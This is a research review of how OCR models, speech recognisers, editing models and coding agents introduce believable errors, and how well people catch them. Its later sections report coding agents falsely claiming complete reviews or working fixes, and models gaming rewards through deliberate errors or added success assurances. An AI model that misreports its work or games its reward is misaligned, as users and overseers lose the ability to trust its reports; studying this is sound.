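Lee, Mohta and colleagues' *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, an earlier version of the study, found that the kind of damage strongly affected how often vision-language models restored the original word. On two collections of technical documents, the models did so in 38% to 80% of their errors on lookalikes, 18% to 69% on scrambled words and under 2% on random letters.

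Bayes' rule predicts this order. Suppose each changed letter multiplies the odds in favour of the printed form over the real word by 20. "Prbolem" differs from "problem" in two places, so the image favours it by 400 to 1. If the prior favours "problem" by 1,000 to 1, the model writes "problem". With seven changed letters, the image would favour the printed form by 20⁷, or 1.28 billion to 1, which would outweigh almost any prior. The same arithmetic may explain why long words survive, since scrambling usually moves more of their letters.

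*LinguDistill* (2026), which describes a method for restoring language skills in a vision-language model, offers more direct evidence about the prior. The treated model failed on 11 of 50 nonsense words, while the version with the weaker prior failed on 4. The treated model read PEAEC as "peace", and elsewhere it shortened 25.9 to 25.

Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. In the earlier Amazon tests, scrambling reduced accuracy less for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL than for the 4-billion-parameter version. But when the larger model misread a scrambled word in a scientific paper, it wrote the original word 69% of the time, compared with 54% for the smaller one. As with the better JBIG2 encoders, a reader would have fewer errors to find but would be less likely to notice each one.

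The earlier version called rewriting a fundamental characteristic of vision-language models. The results for Gemini-3-Flash contradict this, at least for clearly printed English. However, Lee and colleagues scored it on only 456 of the 500 pages because they excluded pages that a model failed to process. In Korean, its error rate rose by 1.3 to 2.1 points.

### Fewer errors on archive pages, and harder ones to find

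The case for vision-language models is stronger on real documents. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested 17 systems on 175 pages from Uruguay's military dictatorship, mostly typewritten and scanned from noisy microfilm. On the median page, Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode got 5% of the words wrong, compared with 22% for the best older program, PP-OCRv5.

The models had instructions to preserve the spelling, mark unreadable passages as illegible and not invent missing text. Qwen 3.6 still corrected the typist's "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged, so a historian can't rely on it either to copy spelling or to standardise it. Another model, Surya, made fewer corrections but often read unclear Spanish words as English ones. docTR didn't appear to correct spelling at all, but its ordinary misreadings also changed the text.

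The models sometimes replaced a word with a different one that fitted the sentence. Gardella and colleagues worry most about names and dates, because they are hard to infer from context. In an archive used to investigate human rights abuses, one wrong surname can matter more than fifty garbled articles and prepositions, yet it barely affects the error rate.

Vision-language models also fail loudly. Qwen 3.6's character error rate was 1.7% on the median page but averaged 11.2%, because a few pages had very high error rates. Some models got stuck repeating the same few characters, often after a long row of dots. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026), which tests models on the script used for Hindi, reports that blur raised DeepSeek-OCR's character error rate from 3.6% to 111.8%. The rate can exceed 100% because added characters count as errors. Blur hardly changed the error rate of EasyOCR,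 an older program.

A missing passage may be harder to notice than a repeated one. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows a clean page with three scores, for environmental, social and governance performance. The model Logics-Parsing-v2 returned all three scores but dropped the label "Social" and its 25% weight. The remaining text contains nothing false, and a reader might think the gap was part of the original layout.

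### Guessing what the damage has hidden

Even a perfect reader can't copy a character that damage has destroyed. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KIE-HVQA, which tests whether models report that they can't read such characters. It has 400 test questions about identity cards, receipts, invoices, prescriptions and similar documents, with blur or other damage over the characters that contain the answer. In one example, damage to a food label hid the second digit of the carbohydrate content, leaving only the 5 and the ".1g" legible. Qwen2-VL-7B answered "54.1g".

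The researchers sorted the characters into three groups and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to treat each group differently:

1. It copies clear characters.
2. It includes a damaged character that a person could still recognise, but marks it as partly hidden.
3. It leaves out a character that nobody could recognise and marks the gap.

Training used three rewards, based on how closely the clear characters, the damaged characters and the final answer each matched the correct text. With only the reward for clear characters, the score on damaged ones was 44.2, compared with 61.3 with all three.

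In the version published at NeurIPS, He and colleagues report an improvement of about 28 percentage points over GPT-4o in what they call hallucination-free accuracy. Their system averages 58.05, compared with 30.21 for GPT-4o and 35.03 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

That gap probably overstates the difference in caution. GPT-4o scored only 22.8 on the clear characters, yet on ordinary OCR tests it matched the trained model in one category and was not far behind in the other two. Part of its low score on KIE-HVQA may therefore come from not following a reporting format that the other model had been trained on. The trained model still scored only 55.5 on clear characters, so it is not ready to process prescriptions unattended.

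OCR-Robust tests newer models, but on reasoning about text instead of copying it. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) asked 18 systems 812 questions about clean images, then repeated the questions with the images distorted in five ways, at three strengths each. Their "worst-case retention" is the lowest accuracy under any of these 15 conditions divided by the accuracy on clean images.

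On documents, receipts, signs and similar images, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 74.7% to about 60% under the most harmful distortion (a worst-case retention of 0.799), while Gemini-3-Flash's fell from 80.7% to about 74%. Accuracy fell further on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the highest accuracy on clean ones, at 78.2%, but dropped to about 49%, while Gemini-3-Flash dropped from 71.5% to about 62%. Choosing between these two models by clean score would therefore have meant choosing the less accurate one for distorted charts.

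OCR-Robust prompted the models to give only the answer, which left them little room to express doubt. The results therefore show how often damage causes wrong answers, but not how often a model would have warned the user.

The models of late 2026 still read damaged pages less well than clean ones. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* tests 58 models, released up to September 2026, on clean pages and on photographed or re-shared versions of the same pages. Their average score out of 100 was 11.6 points lower on the altered versions. Claude Opus 5 lost 7.7 points and Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 4.2. The score doesn't separate believable errors from garbled ones.

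### Tags around doubtful words

Guan et al. (2026), in *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, let the model guess but train it to tag the parts it is likely to have gotten wrong. If braces stand for the tags, the invoice line would become "Amount due: 1,{8}40.00", so the reader gets a best guess and knows which digit to check.

According to Paper Notes, a website that summarises research papers, the model should tag a word when its reading of that word is unreliable, regardless of how bad the image looks. If a word is badly blurred but the model can work it out from the sentence, the model should leave it untagged.

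Training has two stages. The researchers first ran an ordinary model on damaged pages, compared its output with the true text and put tags around its mistakes. They trained the model on these examples, which taught it what tagged text looks like. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produced several transcriptions of each page, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

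R = (1 − e) + λ · η · e · F,

with a minimum of zero. Here e is the share of the text that is wrong, F measures the quality of the tags from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.9. The factor η is normally 1.

F combines precision, the share of tagged words that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong words that have tags. It gives precision more weight, which discourages a model from tagging everything. For a page of 100 words with 16 errors, the formula gives these rewards:

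| What the model tags | Precision | Recall | F | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0% | 0 | 0.840 |
| Every word | 16% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.868 |
| 10 wrong words and 3 correct ones | 77% | 63% | 0.74 | 0.946 |
| Exactly the 16 wrong words | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.984 |

A model might also make errors on purpose to earn credit for tagging them. With λ below 1, a page with perfectly tagged errors always scores less than a page with no errors. When the researchers set λ to 1, the tagging score rose to 0.811, but word accuracy fell to 0.767 because the model was making deliberate errors.

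An extra error can raise the reward under this formula, although Paper Notes concludes that it always lowers it. Suppose a model has 10 untagged errors in 100 words and can't tell which they are. If it adds five deliberate errors and tags only those, precision is 100%, F is about 0.71 and the reward rises from 0.90 to about 0.95. The trained model doesn't seem to have exploited this much, since its word accuracy was 0.839, almost the same as the 0.840 of an untagged baseline built on the same model.

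Missing text next to a tag counts as tagged, so a model could skip a difficult passage and get credit for tagging it. To discourage this, the scoring also includes a factor η, which halves the credit for tagging if the lengths of the output and the true text differ too much.

The best model reached an F1 score of 0.685 (F1 gives precision and recall equal weight) with a recall of 0.620, which implies a precision of about 0.77. This is close to the third row of the table. On such a page, the model would tag about 13 words, including ten of the 16 wrong ones. A user who checked the tagged words would cut the errors from 16 to about six, but roughly one in 15 of the other 87 words would still be wrong.

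Without this training, GPT-4o scored 0.039, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.163 and Claude Opus 4 0.205. An automatic detector based on the model's own probabilities reached 0.410, and one based on disagreement among five models reached 0.491. All these figures come from book pages that the researchers had damaged artificially. The tags may work less well on documents where the numbers matter most, such as invoices, because a total gives a model much less context for judging its own reading than a sentence in a novel does.

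### Words that nobody spoke

A recording that contains only silence or noise is speech recognition's equivalent of a blank page. The correct transcript is empty, so any text the model produces is a hallucination. Word error rate is undefined for these recordings because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero.

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, learned from 680,000 hours of internet audio that nobody had checked by hand. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) explains that some of the silence, noise and music in these recordings probably came with unrelated text. Whisper could therefore have learned to write fluent sentences when there is no speech.

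Koenecke et al. (2024) found unsupported content in about 1% of Whisper transcripts, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). They judged roughly 38% of those cases potentially harmful or misleading, or about four transcripts in every 1,000. Unsupported content was more common in transcripts of recordings with long pauses or weak vocal activity.

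The rate is far higher on recordings without speech. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Barański et al., in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. The invented text was often repeated acknowledgements, phrases from subtitles or applause markers. An invented "yes" after a pause is harder to recognise in a transcript than a stray subtitle credit, and it could change the meaning of a police interview record.

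Newer recognisers have the same weakness. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, tested several on files that contained only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for 25.2% of the files and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. The rate was 4.5% for a model trained to account for uncertainty in the audio signal. The files differ from those of Barański et al., so the lower figures don't prove that recognisers have improved since Whisper. None of these rates can be used as an error rate for medical dictation, where the pauses, background noise and vocabulary are different, so a hospital would have to measure that rate on its own recordings.

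A recogniser that never wrote anything would score a perfect 0% for inventing text on noise, so the paper on steering Whisper also counts the recordings of real speech that a remedy wrongly leaves untranscribed. These omissions matter because a transcript can read just as smoothly with a sentence missing as with one invented.

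## What do language models damage when they edit documents and code?

Unlike a transcription system, which only has to copy, a model that edits a document has to make the requested changes and copy everything else exactly. A user who asked for one change has little reason to reread the rest.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested how well the content of documents survives repeated editing. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, genealogy, crystallography and weaving. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (usually words or parts of words), a set of editing tasks, and related documents that the tasks don't require.

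### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

To score an edit, researchers normally need a correct version for comparison, and DELEGATE-52 has 2,125 editing tasks. Laban and colleagues avoided writing the answers by pairing each instruction with its inverse. One environment uses the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation:

1. The model splits the ledger into separate files, one for each category of expense.
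2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges those files into a single ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original.

A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any change in its content is damage. The model then uses the ledger it returned for the next pair of tasks, such as converting the amounts to euros and back. Ten pairs make 20 interactions.

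For each field, the researchers wrote a parser, a program that breaks a document into its parts, and a formula that scores how closely the parts of two documents match. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not change the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it.

They also asked GPT 5.4 to judge whether two documents had the same meaning. For documents of roughly the right length, its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the parser scores. Model judges tended to give high ratings to documents that resembled the original but contained serious errors. Some of the disagreement may come from the parsers, which can also miss errors.

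### What was left after 20 interactions

The table shows the scores of six of the 19 models. A score of 100 means that all the content survived. The last column gives the share of runs in which the score fell by at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
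| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three strongest models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues called a model "ready" for a field if it scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was ready for 11 of the 52 fields.

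The damage came mostly in sudden large drops, although the averages suggest steady wear. For every model, drops of at least 10 points in one round trip account for at least 80% of the total loss. This makes early spot checks misleading. Only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had such a drop in the first round trip, so a user who carefully checked that round trip would usually find little wrong and might stop checking.

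The low scores don't come from models ignoring their instructions. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps, and in 94% of them the editing model had attempted all or part of the task. It had attempted only part of the task in one step in six, which probably makes the scores slightly too high, because a simpler edit is easier to reverse.

A small experiment with six photographs and nine image-editing models had worse results. The best models scored about 30 after 20 interactions, although the scoring formula for images was different.

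### Missing entries and wrong entries

A document can lose points because content is missing or because content is present but wrong. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting elements such as ledger entries or ingredients:

coverage = elements in the result / elements in the original (at most 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

Suppose a ledger has ten transactions and the score is the share that are right. After a round trip, nine remain and two of those have wrong amounts. Coverage is 0.9 and the score is 0.7, so deletion accounts for 0.1 of the loss and corruption for 0.2. If the model had also invented a tenth transaction, coverage would be 1 and the whole loss of 0.3 would count as corruption.

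For the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, deletion accounts for 70–73% of the loss. For Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, it accounts for only 22–27%. Applying these shares to the final scores gives a rough breakdown in points:

| Model | Total loss | Deleted | Present but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4o | 85 | 60–62 | 23–26 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 34 | 7–9 | 25–27 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 27 | 6–7 | 20–21 |

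Sonnet's total loss is less than half of GPT 4o's, but Sonnet leaves about as much wrong content in the document. Nearly all of its advantage comes from deleting less. A ledger's owner would probably throw away GPT 4o's version, which would be missing more than half of its entries, but might well file Sonnet's, which would be almost full length.

In this sense, more capable models do fail more quietly. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein similarly says that fewer hallucinations don't comfort him, and compares them to an iceberg that is mostly under water. But the figures don't show that hidden errors increase. About three-fifths of the content GPT 4o keeps is wrong, compared with just over a quarter for Sonnet and a fifth for Opus. A single entry in the stronger model's ledger is therefore more likely to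 be right, even though the ledger as a whole has fewer visible signs of its errors.

The size of the shift is uncertain, partly because the element counts cover only 38 of the 52 fields. When Laban and colleagues labelled individual failures by type, deletion accounted for 28% of them for Opus and 43% for GPT 4o, a much narrower gap than in the element counts. The labels don't record severity, so a reply that breaks off halfway through the ledger counts the same as one altered amount. Both methods show a smaller share of deletion for Opus than for GPT 4o, but by the second method, even GPT 4o's failures are mostly corruption.

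Deletions can also be hard to notice. The researchers suggest that users may see that a document has shrunk, but they didn't test this, and losing one transaction out of 200 would hardly change the length.

### Is this a fair test of editing?

In the main experiment, the models had to write out the whole document again after every instruction. Coding agents usually have a command that replaces one passage and leaves the rest of the file unchanged, which removes most opportunities for accidental changes.

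Laban and colleagues ran a second experiment in which four GPT models could read, write and delete files and run Python programs. The models scored about 6 points lower on average than they did without these tools. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. But the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, had no command for replacing a passage. Its writing tool replaced the whole file, so a model that used it ran the same risk as a model without tools. A model could have written a Python program to make a precise change, but GPT 5.4 relied on code alone for only 45% of its edits, and GPT 4.1 for only 10%. The experiment shows that this basic set of tools didn't help, but not how much a better set would.

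A replacement command would also help less with the ledger than with a spelling mistake, because splitting the ledger moves every entry. The safest method would be to have the model assign each entry to a category and a program move the text unchanged. An entry could still end up in the wrong file, but its amount would stay the same.

Later studies of targeted edits found less damage, but still some. In *PatchWrite* (2026), a language model proposed one-line corrections to scientific manuscripts, and the software accepted a correction only if the manuscript still compiled. About 85% of the accepted corrections passed a strict check that they had fixed the fault, while the other 15% compiled but did not pass.

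*WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents on real Word documents. Each task was to correct the formatting of one object, such as a table or a header. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, completed 60% of the tasks, compared with 43% for people working in Word, who often overlooked one of the required changes. When the instructions named only the object and the agent had to work out the right format, Claude Code left the rest of the document unchanged in 89.6% of cases. If each edit carried the same independent risk, about 11% of documents would have no unintended changes after 20 edits (0.896²⁰). Some of those changes would be trivial formatting, but Ding and colleagues also found altered text.

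Some agents edited the code inside the Word file directly and broke its internal references. Word may then refuse to open the file, which is a loud failure, or open it and silently discard the edit. *WordEval* (2026), a similar test of eight agent systems, found that even the strongest did worse when a task combined several edits.

DELEGATE-52 also tests an unusual way of working, since few people would split a ledger, merge it, convert it to euros and convert it back. The variety of edits greatly affects the score. In a smaller comparison, GPT 5.4 scored 66.9 after ten round trips with different edits and 87.1 after ten with the same edit.

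After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which makes some of the same points. It describes the benchmark as a stress test with a simplified harness. It puts the loss at roughly 19–34% for strong models and under 1% for Python, and says the test did not measure whether models completed their tasks or satisfied users. It also says commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools, which is plausible, but it includes no measurements of such systems.

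The test was easier than office work in other ways, because the documents were short. In an experiment on five fields, GPT 5.4's final score fell from 91.4 for documents of about 1,000 tokens to 59.9 for documents of about 10,000. Damage also kept accumulating beyond 20 interactions, and it had not levelled off after 100 for any of the four models tested.

The newest model in the study dates from March 2026, and its successors appear to have no published DELEGATE-52 scores. GPT 4o scored 14.7 and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5, so the leading models of late 2026 probably lose considerably less than 25%. No one seems to have rerun the study with a modern editing tool, though a rerun would settle much of the argument about the harness.

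### Code that runs and does the wrong thing

The good results for Python concern existing code that a model had to preserve. New code can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a model writes a program to convert the ledger's dollar amounts to euros:

```
try:
    rate = get_exchange_rate("USD", "EUR")
except Exception:
    rate = 1.0
```

If the exchange-rate service is unavailable, the second line would normally stop the program with an error message. The last two lines catch the error and set the rate to 1, so a payment of $1,640 becomes €1,640 and the report looks normal. Programmers call this swallowing an exception. Placeholder data, such as sample figures a model inserts until the real source is connected, has the same effect if nobody removes it.

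*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent's fix did nothing. A developer reported that a program was failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added a routine to create the tables and said that they would now exist before anything tried to use them. The routine read the database commands in chunks and skipped any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so it created no tables. The developer discovered this only because the original error came back after a restart. If the program had treated a missing table as an empty one, it might have kept running with no data.

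Repairs can also hide errors. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) had models keep sets of related files consistent while the source information changed. In one case, a repair reduced failed checks from three to two but increased wrong items from four to six, because the model had adjusted the packaging files to match a product file that was itself wrong. The files now agreed with one another, so a user who looked only at the checks would have thought the work was improving.

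Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* tested more recent models on building programs in stages, with a total of 196 stages. GPT-6 Astra solved 69% of them by the benchmark's "core" measure but only 16% by its "strict" one, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 71% and 14%. A user who tried only the main functions could easily conclude that most of the work was finished.

### Reports of work that nobody did

Few users read all the code or reopen every file, so they depend on the agent's report. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relates a case described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. It reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks,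 including one to modify code that didn't exist.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security problems, and asked them to describe how they had scoped each review. All the files fitted within each model's working memory, so the task was feasible. The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the model. The table shows results for four of the models, with 100 runs each.

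| Model | Read every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention a gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of all 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, they either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. They made 409 false claims of a full review, while 366 reviews covered every file. So even if the agents described every complete review as complete, 53% of the claims of a full review would have been false.

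The researchers planted defects, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file. This is unsurprising, since they had read less, but it means the false claims hid real faults. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the reports into the categories in the table by comparing each one with a list of the unread files. This is much easier than judging whether two ledgers have the same meaning.

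False claims are also common in ordinary work. Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37%). "Unfaithful" includes claims that go beyond the agent's evidence, so some may have been true. In a separate set of 339 claims from cases where a user objected and the agent backed down, 69% overstated the success of the task. Dealing with each problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. Those averages exclude false claims that nobody challenged, whose consequences could be much worse.

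Training may encourage such reports. If a grader rewards an answer for sounding finished, a model can score higher by claiming success than by admitting that something is missing. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a system trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate.

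Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with records of their work. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine described the work as complete. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports that described the work as partly complete or failed conflicted with the records. A user with time to check only some of an agent's work would therefore do better to start with the tasks it reports as finished.

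## Can people spot believable errors?

People are most likely to spot an error by eye when the original is beside the output and they know that something has changed. Hofer and Böhme (2026), in *When the Codec Hallucinates*, gave 115 computer science students both advantages. The students imagined that a photograph they had posted online had spread to another platform. Each student compared 12 originals with the copies that someone else had supposedly received, for a total of 1,380 image views.

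Six of each student's copies were miscompressed. Of the others, three were JPEGs, two came from learned codecs that had not changed the meaning of the scene, and one was identical to the original, to test attention. Students were told that the two images differed and asked whether they could see any difference. Those who said yes then answered three questions on a six-point scale from "certainly not" to "certainly". The table shows how far miscompression shifted the average answer compared with the other copies, after adjusting for the scene and the student.

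| Question | Shift, in steps on the scale | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Could the differences cause a misunderstanding? | +0.98 | 0.86 |
| Did they come from deliberate editing? | +0.99 | 0.78 |
| Did they come from uncontrolled distortion? | −0.71 | 0.64 |

The effect size d is the shift divided by the typical spread of the answers, and researchers usually call 0.8 or more large. The second row matters most when people are settling a dispute. If an insurer compares a received photograph with the original and finds that a ring has vanished, the insurer may suspect the sender of forgery. Only 32% of the students had heard of learned compression, so few of them had another explanation.

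These shifts are relative, and the absolute ratings are less dramatic. Across the 18 miscompressed images, the average rating was 3.5 for editing, the middle of the scale, and 4.1 for distortion. Students thought distortion was the more likely cause for 13 of the 18. When an engraved 8 on a camera lens became a 6, they rated distortion 4.6 and editing 2.7. They suspected editing more for a purple bag that had turned blue. The briefing may have influenced them, since it described a study of distortions in transmitted images.

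The study can't show that JPEG would cause fewer misunderstandings at the same file size, because the JPEG copies used between 0.6 and 1.35 bits per pixel and the miscompressed ones between 0.08 and 0.47. The copies from other learned codecs are a fairer comparison, because most of them were about as small as the miscompressed ones.

### How many changes the students missed

The results for individual images add up to these totals:

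| Copy shown beside the original | Views | Student saw no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Miscompressed | 690 | 36 (5%) |
| Other learned compression | 230 | 25 (11%) |
| JPEG | 345 | 79 (23%) |
| Identical | 115 | 109 (95%) |

The 5% miss rate is probably an underestimate for the changes that matter, because Hofer and Böhme didn't record which difference each student noticed. In one picture, a red wind sock had lost its colour. Every student saw a difference, but they thought the picture no more likely to mislead than a control copy that kept the colour. Hofer and Böhme suspect that many had noticed only the blurrier background.

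The conditions also made the errors easier to spot. The researchers picked the miscompressions by hand, and they cropped and enlarged some scenes where the changed detail was tiny. Students had no time limit. Even so, 35% saw no difference when open window shades appeared closed, and 14% saw none when people disappeared from a lawn in Paris.

### Looking without the original

Ordinary viewers have only the copy they received. Hofer and Böhme reviewed earlier studies in which people judged whether pictures had been edited, and found accuracies between 40% and 60%. Guessing would get 50% if half the pictures were edited. In one of these studies, with 400 non-experts, complex scenes were harder to judge, but the size of the edited area made no difference. Participants in *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (2026) knew that AI might have altered some of the doctors' notes they saw, but they flagged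 only 35.9% of the altered ones, and more than half of their flags were on genuine notes.

Nobody appears to have measured how often people spot a miscompression without seeing the original. A rate near 95% seems very unlikely, since someone who sees a clean 6 on a lens has no reason to suspect that the original showed an 8.

### Programmers, doctors and lawyers

Professionals know their subject, so they might notice a wrong output that a layperson would accept. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of whom were professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that stops a program with an error if a stated condition is false, so a good one turns a silent failure into a loud one. Each programmer judged ten assertions. About half of the assertions were wrong,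 and most were written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct and 49% of the wrong ones as wrong. They did better than guessing, because they rejected wrong assertions almost twice as often as correct ones (49% against 26%). Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or not, so a manager could not have used it to decide which reviews to trust. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted who did better.

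The hardest case was a function that returns the items two lists have in common, each listed once. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1]. The wrong assertion gave [1, 1] as the answer, keeping the duplicate from the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it recognised the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function accepted it. Across all the functions, programmers who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who missed one.

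Radiologists did better in *RadMatch* (2026), where four of them looked for errors in reports, some of which contained planted mistakes. In reports with five to seven planted errors, they logged an average of 4.2 errors. If all of those were planted, they found between 60% and 84% of the planted errors. They also raised few false alarms, logging three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors. However, their only task was to find errors, and a doctor signing reports at the end of a shift reads differently. The radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings they logged to be clinically insignificant, although the researchers had meant every planted error to matter.

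Missing content seems to be harder to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published detection rates for omissions. Twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words, with a mean of 61.8%, even though the surrounding text made the gaps evident. Clinicians who had the source document next to a summary found 50.4% of the summary's omissions.

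*From Process to Evidence* (2026) illustrates the difference with an example from law. A lawyer can look up a cited case to check that it exists, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. There seems to be no controlled study of how many planted errors lawyers catch, but in real cases they sometimes miss even errors that are easy to check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a filing that cited nonexistent cases. Neither the lawyer nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on those cases in an order that an appeal court later threw out.

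Human checking can still remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those notes may have been easier to correct than a fluent AI summary because some misheard words make no sense in a sentence.

### When the machine has already given an answer

Seeing an AI's answer first may change how a reviewer judges a case. Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, in an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists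 gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap could come from losing the help of a correct suggestion. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals below their accuracy without AI advice. This suggests that losing correct help isn't the whole explanation. The review also says that people defer to a system more when its answer is harder to check independently.

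The mammogram suggestions were bare categories, so people can overrely on a machine even when its output has no persuasive wording. Fluent, confident language might make the problem worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

The nearest evidence comes from the programmers. Kaufman and colleagues put a plain-English explanation beside some of the assertions. The explanations did not improve accuracy overall, even when exact. With explanations that left out part of the condition, confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5 and accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 62.7% with no explanation. The difference in accuracy could be chance, but accuracy with these incomplete explanations was also significantly lower than with exact ones.

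### When errors become rare

About half the assertions in the programming experiment were wrong, as were 30% of the mammogram suggestions after the first ten. Working systems can be far more accurate. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of clinical summaries that found hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A reader would see a hallucination in about one of every 68 cases, and may have stopped checking before one appears.

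A reviewer's objections are also less reliable when errors are rare. If only five in every 100 assertions were wrong and the programmers kept the same accuracy, they would reject about 27 assertions, roughly 25 of which would be correct. A reviewer whose objections nearly always turn out to be mistaken will probably object less often, and so miss more of the real errors.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested part of this argument on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts had errors, instead of the true 30%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups to check them. In a separate test, the same model caught 32% of planted defects with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. So a reviewer that believes errors are rare can miss many that it could have found. These results come from one AI model, and people may react more or less strongly to the same information.

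### Do warnings and side-by-side views help?

**Marking doubtful passages** has some support from a small trial. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that flags possible omissions and hallucinations in medical summaries. Three clinicians reviewed documents randomly assigned to appear with or without flags. All three covered more of the true omissions with the flags, but this measure favours the system because it counts an omission as covered if the software flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. With the flags, all three also highlighted more true omissions themselves. The researchers did not score the edited summaries, so the trial doesn't show whether the final text was better.

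Marks can also mislead readers who assume that an unmarked passage is correct. For example, the tags for doubtful words in transcriptions missed more than a third of the wrong words.

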